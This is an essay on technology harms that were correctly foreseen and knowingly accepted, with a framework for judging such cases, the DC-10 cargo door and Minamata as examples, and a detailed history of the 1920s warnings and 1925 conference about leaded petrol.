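# Technology harms that were correctly foreseen and knowingly accepted

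## What counts as foreseeing a harm and accepting it

Sometimes somebody correctly predicts that a new technology will cause harm, and the people in charge hear the prediction but go ahead anyway. Leaded petrol, the refrigerants known as CFCs, the overuse of antibiotics and the burning of fossil fuels all have histories of roughly this kind. These histories are of some practical interest now that the developers and regulators of artificial intelligence have warnings of their own to deal with.

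On 12 June 1972 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, then a new airliner, lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down into it. The control cables ran through that floor, and the pilots barely managed to land. Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the fuselage. On 27 June, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, he wrote to his superiors. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, he told them that he expected the design to cause the loss of aircraft over its twenty-odd years of service, and that Convair should raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas at once. Convair's managers did not raise it, by most accounts because they feared having to pay for the changes. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door minutes after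 leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### A four-part test

A foreseen harm is one that someone predicted before it occurred, or before anyone measured it, with roughly the right cause and roughly the right size. Knowing acceptance means going ahead, or carrying on, after the warning has reached the people who decide. A case has to meet four conditions to count as both:

1. The warning has a date, and the date falls before the decision or before anyone had measured the harm.
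2. The warning names roughly the right cause and roughly the right size.
3. The warning reached the people who had the power to decide.
4. Those people went ahead, or carried on.

Most excluded cases fail the condition about cause and size. A general warning that aeroplanes will kill people, for example, does not count as foreseeing a crash caused by a faulty cargo door. "Roughly" has no exact limit, but a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is still useful to whoever must decide, and one that is wrong by a factor of a hundred probably is not.

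Forecasts of harms that may never happen are harder to judge. Tim Healy's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* gives the example of a nuclear power station on the coast. Everyone expects the plant to warm the nearby sea, while a major explosion is improbable. Both are undesired, but Healy calls only the explosion a "risk". Measuring the water temperature can show whether a forecast of warming was right. But a forecast of a one-in-a-hundred chance of explosion could be accurate or badly wrong about the odds whether or not the plant explodes.

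The DC-10 meets the test, but Applegate's famous memo is not enough to show it. The memo predicted when the harm would happen, what would cause it and how large it would be. It reached Convair's managers, who could have spoken up but could not order a change to the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA could order one, and they were warned by other routes. FAA inspectors knew that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On 6 July 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, wrote to the head of the FAA about the Windsor accident and raised concerns about both the door and the floor (*Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98*). The FAA settled for what Time called a "gentleman's agreement", under which the manufacturer would make its own fix in its own time. The NTSB's letter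 therefore shows that an agency able to order a change had been warned, although the memo has the best statement of the size of the harm.

### When acceptance happens

People can accept a harm before a product's first sale. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the health effects of leaded petrol at a hearing in the United States in 1925, but it still went on sale across the country. Refusing a product is easiest at this point, because few customers or factories depend on it yet.

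People can also discover a danger and accept it once a product is already in use, as happened with the DC-10. By the summer of 1972, airlines had bought the aircraft and built timetables around it, so a regulator who wanted to be safe would have had to ground a fleet.

In other cases nobody holds the power to refuse, and acceptance happens by default. Smog built up as millions of people bought cars that each added a little pollution, and no ministry ever decided that a city should have it. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. In such cases, the condition that the warning reached "the people who had the power to decide" has to be read more loosely, to mean the people who could have created a power to refuse, usually a legislature, and who left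 things as they were. This is a weaker form of acceptance, and it is harder to blame anyone for it.

Harms are also often accepted by default. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a successful lawsuit for negligence or nuisance typically requires evidence of harm, and that legislators and agencies often wait for such evidence too. Unless an official already has a duty to approve a product, there may be nobody who has to act on a correct prediction.

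### Ignorance, disbelief and concealment

Ignorance is one of several things that can look like knowing acceptance. The synthetic oestrogen in the contraceptive pill passes through the body and the sewage works into rivers, where it feminises male fish. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, lists this among the issues whose lessons emerged only recently. The doctors who first prescribed the pill around 1960 did not know about this harm, so they were not accepting it. The pill stayed on sale after the harm was discovered, so the harm has been knowingly accepted since then, and few people would call that the wrong choice.

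Sincere disbelief is harder to identify because disbelief is so often convenient. Parson discusses an argument about fisheries by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fish stock can bear, and political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range. An official who signs a quota that is too high may honestly believe in it. The DC-10 case is partly similar, since McDonnell Douglas had undertaken to fix the door, and anyone who trusted the fix had no reason to expect a crash. But that trust did not justify leaving the floor unchanged. According to Design News, Applegate argued that even with a perfect door, a bomb or a mid-air collision could empty the hold of air, and the floor would still collapse.

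When a company conceals evidence of a harm, some of the people making decisions know about the harm and others do not. In 1959 Hajime Hosokawa, the doctor at the Chisso company's chemical works in Minamata, Japan, fed the factory's waste to a cat, which developed the nervous disease that was then killing people in the town. Chisso's managers knowingly accepted the harm, because they kept the result secret and continued to discharge mercury until 1968. The townspeople had no chance to accept or refuse it. The government is harder to classify, because university researchers had pointed to mercury that same year, so officials knew much of the truth but lacked the company's proof.

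"Knowing acceptance" therefore describes a particular person or body at a particular date, rather than a technology. One office can knowingly accept a product's harm while another is unaware of it.

### Unintended and unanticipated

"The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic analysis of why purposeful action has unanticipated results. Merton identified five sources. People may lack the knowledge to foresee the results. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any other, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require them to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change people's behaviour so that it no longer comes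 true.

Merton's "immediacy of interest" is the concept closest to knowing acceptance, except that the decision-maker doesn't consider the possible harm. It covers a manager who never thinks about the cargo floor, but not one who has read a memo about it.

Merton also gave two cautions about method. A consequence may have many causes, which makes it hard to attribute to a single action, a point Healy repeats. People may also claim afterwards that they intended what merely happened to them. With technological harms, people are more often tempted to claim instead that nobody could have known.

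Merton's choice of "unanticipated" mattered because the word differs in meaning from "unintended". A result is unintended if it was no part of anyone's purpose, and unanticipated if nobody foresaw it. Every unanticipated result is also unintended, but people can foresee a result without intending it. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and tells the patient not to drive. A road accident would be unintended, but the doctor has clearly anticipated it. Merton later used the two words as synonyms, and "unintended consequences" has since become the standard phrase for both, usually implying surprise.

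The phrase "unintended consequences" can be politically useful because it suggests that nobody foresaw the harm. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on Vietnam policy inside the American government, argued in 1972 against the popular view that the United States had stumbled step by step into a quagmire. He found that successive presidents had received detailed advice about where each step would lead. Knowingly accepted harms, such as the poisoning caused by leaded petrol, are anticipated but not intended, and the phrase obscures that combination.

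### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known explanation of why societies control technology badly is that they don't know its effects early enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change because few people depend on it, but its effects are unknown because they appear only once it is in wide use. As quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the effects are plain, but by then firms, workers, users and other technologies have adjusted to the technology, a condition he called entrenchment.

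Collingridge thought something could be done about the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the rest of his work, much of which deals with remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open, and favouring those with low fixed costs when nobody knows how much a mistake would cost to undo. He also wanted scrutiny of a technology to continue long after its launch.

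This account does not easily explain harms that someone foresaw, because the knowledge came early. The FAA knew about the blown hatch before the DC-10 had carried a paying passenger. If ignorance were the only problem, early warnings should have led to early control.

Parson explains that people can foresee a new technology's harm early when the technology does its damage through a familiar mechanism, whereas Collingridge assumed that a new technology has unknown effects. Lead was a known poison long before anyone added it to petrol, and engineers understood what a pressure difference does to a floor. Parson counts most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years as cases of this type. He adds that advocates of control often lose the first dispute or two, and that catching up later counts as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay.

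Collingridge does have a defence. In the passage that Genus and Stirling quote, he wrote that too little can be known early on "to warrant controlling" the technology. A warning can be correct and still fall short of what officials think warrants action. Read this way, the dilemma survives as a dispute about how much proof is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which action on incomplete information may turn out to be useless or harmful. Even this reading leaves out decision-makers who are convinced and carry on regardless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a separate heading, "indifference", for companies that know the risks of a product and calculate that continued sales are worth more.

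It is difficult to say how common such cases are. Most of the European Environment Agency's case studies are what it calls "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The collection shows that the pattern recurs across many industries. It can't be used to estimate a rate, because the agency chose the topics on the advice of its editors and advisers and asked people already deeply involved in each subject to write about it.

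### Four terms

An external cost is a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision and profit from it. Suppose a dye works saves £10,000 a year by emptying its vats into a river, and the fishermen downstream lose £30,000. The town as a whole is £20,000 worse off, but the owner is still better off. Parson thinks innovation typically follows a version of this pattern, with immediate benefits for identifiable people and delayed harms spread thinly over everyone.

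Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the further in the future it falls. The usual formula divides a sum by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years. £1,000 of damage fifty years from now counts as about £87 today at a rate of 5 per cent, and about £608 at 1 per cent. Two officials who agree on every fact about a harm can therefore differ sevenfold on how much to spend to prevent it because they use different discount rates.

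The burden of proof is the rule, written or assumed, about who must show what. An untested food colouring stays off the shelves if its maker must show that it is safe, but goes on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous. Andrews describes a related difference between precaution, which governs whether an innovation may be used at all, and risk management, which governs how much of it may be used and under what conditions. Some critics he cites find little practical difference, because the two rely on such similar assessments.

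Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Applegate's memo about the DC-10 is famous because the aircraft crashed, and other manufacturers' files may well hold equally blunt memos about aircraft that flew safely for thirty years. Requiring a dated document guards against false memories of having known, but it doesn't show how much the warning stood out from others when it arrived.

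### Why the label is not a verdict

Accepting a foreseen harm can be the right decision, as in the example of the doctor and the painkiller. Parson's figures for electricity give a larger example. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put eventual cancer deaths at about 4,000. Respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A government that refused nuclear power because it foresaw accidents, and burned coal instead, could easily have chosen the greater harm.

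The principle of double effect, which moral philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and there is a proportionately serious reason to allow it. Harmful uses of technology usually meet the conditions about intention, since hardly anyone wants the damage, so the argument is nearly always about proportion. The painkiller is a misleadingly easy case because the patient who gets the relief also gets the drowsiness and has heard about it from the doctor, whereas the passengers who boarded the Turkish Airlines flight in Paris had not been told about the door.

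## Leaded petrol: the warnings of 1922 to 1925 and the decision to sell

Leaded petrol first went on sale at a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. By then a chemist had warned the American government that it would endanger people in busy streets. The country's chief public health officer had asked the manufacturers about the danger, and they had replied that they had done no experiments. The argument went on for another three years, and much of it survives in writing.

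### Engine knock and tetraethyl lead

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and the burning gas pushes the piston back down. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon, but it also heats the mixture, and with ordinary petrol some of it then explodes before the flame from the spark arrives. The driver hears a metallic knock, usually on a hill, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. Knock therefore limited how efficient a car could be. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the printed record of a meeting about leaded petrol, Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, said that cars used about 5 per cent of the energy in their petrol. He thought that engines with higher compression could be at least 50 per cent more efficient.

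In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) describes how Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley, who later invented CFCs, tried hundreds of compounds to stop engine knock. Iodine worked but was expensive and corrosive. Aniline worked too, but Midgley doubted that anyone would put up with the smell. On 9 December 1921 he and his colleagues tried tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid made of lead and a simple hydrocarbon, and about one part in a thousand stopped the knock.

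It was also cheap, since a penny's worth treated a gallon (Kovarik, 2005, *Ethyl*). Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could take a fifth of the market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors called the product "Ethyl", without mentioning lead in the name.

At first the lead fouled spark plugs and valves. The chemists solved this by adding a bromine compound, which combined with the lead and carried more of it out through the exhaust into the street.

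### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to an assistant surgeon general at the US Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health". He noted that early production of tetraethyl lead had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning, and he expected lead oxide dust from exhausts to hang low over busy roads. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes the letter from the National Archives.

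The assistant surgeon general agreed that the danger could be real and wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have carried them out objected that they would take "perhaps a year" and have little practical value, since ordinary use of the petrol would show whether it harmed anyone. He recommended that the Service rely on the industry for data.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to Pierre du Pont, chairman of the chemical company DuPont, which owned a large share of General Motors. Cumming asked whether the firms had considered the public's health, since lead poisoning is "of the cumulative type" and often results from "the daily intake of minute quantities" (quoted in Needleman and Gee). Midgley replied on 30 December, a month before sales began. He wrote that the firms had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental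 data has been ...". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

Other warnings went directly to General Motors. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said that it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. Reid Hunt, a pharmacologist at Harvard, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale and an authority on exhaust fumes and poison gas, also wrote. The company had invited Henderson to study the additive, but he rejected its terms, replying that he wanted more freedom of investigation "than the subordinate relations which you suggest would allow". He later said that other toxicologists had received similar requests and had also insisted on working freely, and that the company then dropped the matter.

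General Motors instead agreed with the US Bureau of Mines that the company would pay for animal experiments and the Bureau would do them. According to Rosner and Markowitz, who follow the contract through its revisions, the Bureau agreed in September 1923 to keep quiet while the work went on. Its officials avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters in case the newspapers saw them. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and by August 1924 the new company wanted to see every manuscript for "comment, criticism, and approval". The Bureau accepted this, which gave the seller a veto over publication of the government's research.

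The warning reached the people who could decide whether to sell leaded petrol before they had sold any, and it was right about the cause. It is less clear whether they believed it. Midgley's letter reads like sincere disbelief, although he admitted in it that nobody had done the tests needed to justify a belief either way.

### The deaths of 1924

The first people to die were workers who made the additive. Several died at the General Motors plant in Dayton and at DuPont's works in New Jersey during 1923 and 1924, and few outsiders noticed. In the last days of October 1924, five of the 49 men in one part of Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died, and another 35 developed tremors, palsies and hallucinations. A manager told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Kovarik, citing a confidential DuPont history, reports that DuPont engineers who visited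 in September had found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate". After the Bayway deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol.

At a press conference, Midgley washed his hands in what he said was the pure additive, though Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, suspects it was glycerine. About a year earlier, Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

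The deaths made the danger widely known but also confused the argument. Concentrated tetraethyl lead attacks the brain within days, and the companies could truthfully say that motorists, who used it diluted a thousandfold, would not go mad. Henderson had made this reply easier by first telling newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could spread mania among passers-by. He said this because General Motors had told him in 1922 that each car would carry a separate tank of undiluted additive. He corrected himself within days. His lasting objection was to the fine lead dust from exhausts, which people would breathe in small amounts every day for years.

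The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Henderson (1925) explained why the experiments could not support that conclusion in a letter of February 1925 to Grace Burnham, who ran the union-backed Workers' Health Bureau. The Bureau of Mines had blown so much air through the animals' chamber that no dust could settle, whereas dust in a garage builds up for months. He proposed running exhaust through the empty chamber for several weeks before putting the animals in to live among the dust. He also expected chemists to find ways of getting still more lead out of the engine, which would "correspondingly increase the health hazard".

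Two days later Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, wrote to Cumming to ask for an inquiry by a public body beyond suspicion. She pointed out that General Motors had started selling the petrol without waiting for the results of the study it was paying for.

Henderson made his best-known prediction that spring. Lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously", he said, that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before "the public and the government awaken to the ...". Needleman and Gee credit the words to the printed proceedings of the Washington conference of May 1925, and Rosner and Markowitz also describe them as a warning to the conference. But the words do not appear in the speeches Henderson made there. Rosner and Markowitz's notes list the *New York Times* of 22 April 1925 among their sources for the passage, and Kovarik describes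 a speech by Henderson in late April that most New York papers covered. The prediction almost certainly comes from that speech, which would make his warning about a month earlier, and more public, than one given at the conference.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming brought the two sides together in Washington for a one-day meeting. The Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales at the start of the month. Cumming opened by admitting that "there are no Federal laws" under which his Service could control the shipment of such a substance between states, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate and inform the public, but only states and cities could ban it. Henderson replied that this lack of power mattered more than the question before them. If petrol were a food, he said, the government could already act, and he wanted Congress to give it the same power over other substances.

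The industry's medical evidence came mainly from Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati who looked after the workers at the Dayton plant. He had painted guinea pigs with leaded petrol and compared them with untreated animals. Both groups contained about the same amount of lead, which Kehoe attributed to lead dust in the room where he kept them, because the company also stored returned cans of the additive there. He had also tested men who worked with leaded petrol and, for comparison, men from an employment agency in Columbus, where nobody had sold it. The Columbus men also had lead in their urine and faeces.

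The other experts could not agree on what this meant. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, said that there must have been a technical error and that the results could not count. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, had found no lead in the excretions of normal people. Howard Haggard of Yale thought that leaded petrol had already contaminated everyone, though Kehoe had picked Columbus to rule that out. Kehoe said that the result surprised him and that his data were not conclusive.

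Henderson tried to estimate how much lead a person in the street would breathe in. He had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000, and he reckoned that exhaust containing a litre of carbon monoxide would also contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead. A man breathes four or five thousand litres of air in ten hours. That much street air would contain a little under half a litre of carbon monoxide, and so roughly half a milligram of lead. The toxicologist Kobert had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Henderson acknowledged that any lead that stuck in the car's exhaust system would reduce the dose.

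Aub's simpler calculation was that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country if all the petrol Americans were about to burn in a year contained the additive. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but he thought somebody must first prove that it would not.

Health officials had tried to settle the question with interviews and letters. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that his staff in Detroit had interviewed 170 men who handled the additive or the petrol and had found no illness due to either. Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist from Ohio, had written to the health departments of thirteen cities, and the eleven that answered knew of no harm. Henderson objected that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild lead poisoning from inhaled lead. He had seen something similar in Danbury, Connecticut, where local doctors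 had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water. Burnham added that the industry had presented about thirty medical examinations to represent tens of thousands of men at the pumps.

Hamilton said that lead poisoning was slow and cumulative, and that she knew of no lead trade that had ever become entirely safe, even in factories with a doctor and a conscientious employer. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during the war when a toxic aircraft varnish killed workers.

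Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, argued for going ahead. He said that Henderson and the health officials only had to decide whether the petrol was a hazard, while the companies also had to consider the nation's oil, which many people then expected to run out within decades. After years of research they had "this apparent gift of God", three cubic centimetres of which would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further. He argued that they would need proof of a hazard to stop, since they could not "quite act on a remote probability", and that giving the additive up merely out of fear would be "an unheard-of blunder". Burnham answered that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed and the 149 it had poisoned.

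Howard's argument had merit, since saving fuel was a real benefit and a society that dropped every product somebody feared would have few products. But he assumed that critics had to prove harm, and slow poisoning takes a long time to prove. Haven Emerson of Columbia University wanted makers to show that any possibly dangerous chemical was harmless before it went on retail sale. Kehoe instead promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the companies would stop distribution "from that moment".

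### The vote on stopping sales

Late in the afternoon Matthias Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, proposed a resolution that he had drafted with Emerson. The resolution was that Cumming appoint a committee of experts to report by 1 January "and that until such time distribution of this substance be discontinued".

The rest of the meeting was about those last words. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene had earlier assured the delegates that street cleaning would wash the lead into the sewers, to form "a very suitable deposit" at the bottom of the Hudson. He now moved to strike the words out, asking where the committee would get its evidence if nobody sold the petrol. Emerson replied that the committee could have all the leaded petrol it needed for tests without a general return to sale. Vaughan said that nobody could discontinue sales because the company had already done so,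 and wanted the committee to decide. The company's representatives disliked the clause even though it described what they were doing. Howard was "inclined to agree" that resuming sales would be a mistake, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. His colleague E. W. Webb called it an implied threat.

Emerson then offered a compromise, which the delegates accepted unanimously. The conference now endorsed "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily. Cumming had no legal power to enforce either version, but under the new wording the suspension was the company's own decision, and the company could choose when to end it.

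Burnham proposed two additions to the resolution. She wanted only public money to pay for the investigation, and a second public conference, with labour represented, to hear the results. Cumming asked whether anyone objected. The man from Pennsylvania said, "Not if you can get the money", and both additions went into the resolution.

The archives make Hayhurst's role look worse than the conference proceedings do. At the conference he read out an Ohio report which found it "very probable" that exhaust lead would do no appreciable harm to the public. He had also written an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* in which he wrote of "complete safety". Rosner and Markowitz found that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation at the time, and that he had secretly passed the Workers' Health Bureau's criticisms to the government so that officials could prepare a reply.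 On 14 May, six days before the conference, he wrote privately about a Public Health Service doctor who thought that lead did not belong in the human body and that the only way to control it was to stop the public using it. Hayhurst wrote that he could "quite agree" with this "wholesome point of view", but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

The letter is one of the plainest statements of knowing acceptance in the record. But Hayhurst also wrote that supervision and regulation could make such hazards safe to handle, so he was accepting a risk whose size he did not know. If he had said that in public, the journal's readers could have argued with his judgement about progress instead of receiving an assurance of safety.

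### The study of 252 men

Cumming appointed seven experts, who are listed in the catalogue entry for the US Public Health Service's *Use of tetraethyl lead gasoline in its relation to public health* (1926). The panel was independent enough to include Edsall, who had told the conference that the evidence clearly showed a hazard, and Hunt, who had warned General Motors in 1922.

They had seven months. Investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati:

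| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Factory workers heavily exposed to lead dust | 61 |

Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, an early sign that the body has absorbed lead, but the doctors saw no obvious lead poisoning among those who worked with the petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled how people handled it.

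The study was too small to be strong evidence, because only 134 of the men had worked with leaded petrol. When a sample of that size contains no case of a disease, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent (by the rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size). Burnham had counted some 767,000 drivers, garage hands and pump attendants who would come into contact with the petrol at work, and 2 per cent of them is more than 15,000 people. In addition, the subjects were all working men, with about two years' exposure at most.

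To assess the general public's exposure, the committee relied on a laboratory test by the Ethyl Corporation in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Hunt used it to make what he called a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of street air, according to Kovarik. A Public Health Service study published around 1961 found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms in the air of three American cities. (Kovarik's text has milligrams, which must be a slip.) Hunt's estimate was too low by a factor of at least 70. New engines retain lead while deposits build up, but they cannot keep storing it for years.

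The committee acknowledged in its report that its work was limited. It wrote that "longer experience may show" that even the slight storage of lead it had observed could lead to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It warned that widespread use of leaded petrol might create conditions "very different from those studied by us". It said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay for its continuation under the Surgeon General.

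That follow-up never took place. The Ethyl Corporation and the scientists it employed did the later studies, and Kehoe, who led the research, wrote that it should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Burnham's clause about public funds had lasted less than a year. Sales resumed in 1926, and from about 1930 until 1976 roughly 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

I would date the government's own acceptance of the harm to 1926 rather than 1922. In 1922 officials had a chemist's warning and no data, but by 1926 their own experts had told them in writing what could go wrong and what it would take to find out, and they let the matter drop.

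### The alcohol alternative

Hamilton and Kettering quarrelled in a corridor during the conference, according to an unpublished memoir by T. A. Boyd, a chemist on Kettering's staff. She called him a murderer and said there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. He offered her twice her salary to name one. The critics were doctors and physiologists, so they never named an alternative in any detail, but Kettering's own laboratory had several alternatives.

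The best-known alternative to lead was ethyl alcohol, the kind in drinks. Kovarik writes that it suppressed knock about as well as lead did when blended into petrol at 10 to 20 per cent, and motorists in Europe and Latin America already used such blends. In October 1921, two months before the discovery of tetraethyl lead, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to a meeting of engineers in Indianapolis on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol. "Alcohol has tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", he told them. It burned cleanly, left no carbon in the cylinders and gave more power. The disadvantages were that engines were harder to start and that alcohol and petrol tended to separate without a third ingredient.

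Supply was a bigger problem. DuPont had estimated in 1919 that replacing petrol entirely with alcohol would take more than half of the country's grain and sugar crops. Midgley preferred to make alcohol from straw, corn stalks and other farm waste, but said that this would cost $2 a gallon, when petrol sold for around 25 cents. Prohibition, which had begun in 1920, made it difficult even for a laboratory to get alcohol.

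Kovarik points out that these calculations were mostly about replacing petrol, while stopping knock only needed a blend. That greatly weakens the crop argument, but supply would still have been a problem. Americans burned about 8.3 billion gallons of petrol in 1921, so a 10 per cent blend would have needed 830 million gallons of alcohol, and the country was distilling about 100 million gallons a year for industry. The cost depended almost entirely on where the alcohol came from. At Midgley's price of $2 a gallon, a 10 per cent blend would have added about 17 cents to a gallon of fuel, compared with a penny for lead. The Ford Motor Company told a member of the 1926 committee that producers were making alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon, and at that price the blend would have added nothing.

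Benzene, which refiners and coke works could supply, was another option. Standard Oil sold a benzene blend in Baltimore, and a few months after the conference Howard described such blends in a letter to Kettering as "equal or superior" to leaded petrol in preventing knock. But benzene is poisonous too, and Howard had told the conference that it caused a dangerous anaemia.

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". That was false, given what his laboratory had tested. He could have defended the narrower claim that lead was the cheapest additive, the easiest to supply in quantity and the one his employer could best control. The delegates at the Washington conference never compared the additives. The *New York World* reported that the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives,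 but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

### Why leaded petrol lasted

Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of a Cincinnati laboratory that the lead industry paid for. For about forty years his group did most of the American research on lead's effects on people. He no longer treated the lead in his Columbus men as a puzzle. He argued that lead was natural in the body, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a certain threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor could notice symptoms.

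The argument was circular, though this was hard to see for those who accepted it. If everybody carries lead, a study that compares exposed people with "normal" people will find only a small difference, and the normal level will look harmless because there is nobody without lead to compare against. To avoid this circularity, someone had to find out how much lead people carried before industry began spreading it.

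Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while working out the age of the Earth from the lead that forms when uranium decays. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. After building a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called it an example of "how wrong one can be", but recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Arctic ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed the result. Patterson meanwhile lost research funding and nearly lost his job, after oil executives on his institute's board put pressure on his dean.

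The two men testified at Senate hearings in 1966, where Kehoe still maintained that leaded petrol was no threat to public health. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman and others then found harm in children whose lead levels were well below the supposed threshold. Doctors now associate lead with damage to the nervous system at 5 micrograms per decilitre, a twelfth of Kehoe's limit for children, and at even lower levels, and no safe level is known.

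The United States gave up leaded petrol only partly because of the medical evidence. Car makers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to meet limits on other exhaust gases, and lead ruins a converter. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from the additive. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners in 1973 to cut lead in stages, and won in court against the Ethyl Corporation in 1976. By 1986 the limit was a tenth of a gram per gallon, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

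### What the critics got right and what they missed

Needleman and Gee report that at the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe. Children's blood lead fell quickly once the phase-out began. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 points per person. The share due to petrol is uncertain, because such estimates combine blood surveys with records of petrol sales, and old paint and pipes supplied some of the lead. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year, mostly from heart disease and strokes in adults, though this figure involves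 a good deal of extrapolation.

The critics of 1925 were right about the cause and right that nobody could control a poison that came out of every car. Almost exactly as Henderson had predicted, leaded petrol came into nearly universal use before the public and the government paid attention.

He was less accurate about the dose. His figure of half a milligram of lead in 4,500 litres of air is about 110 micrograms per cubic metre, more than four times the highest reading in the three-city study and many times the lower ones. But he also believed, like the experts of his day, that serious harm took about a milligram a day, and we now know that far smaller amounts injure children. Because he overestimated the exposure and underestimated the toxicity, his conclusion was more accurate than his figures.

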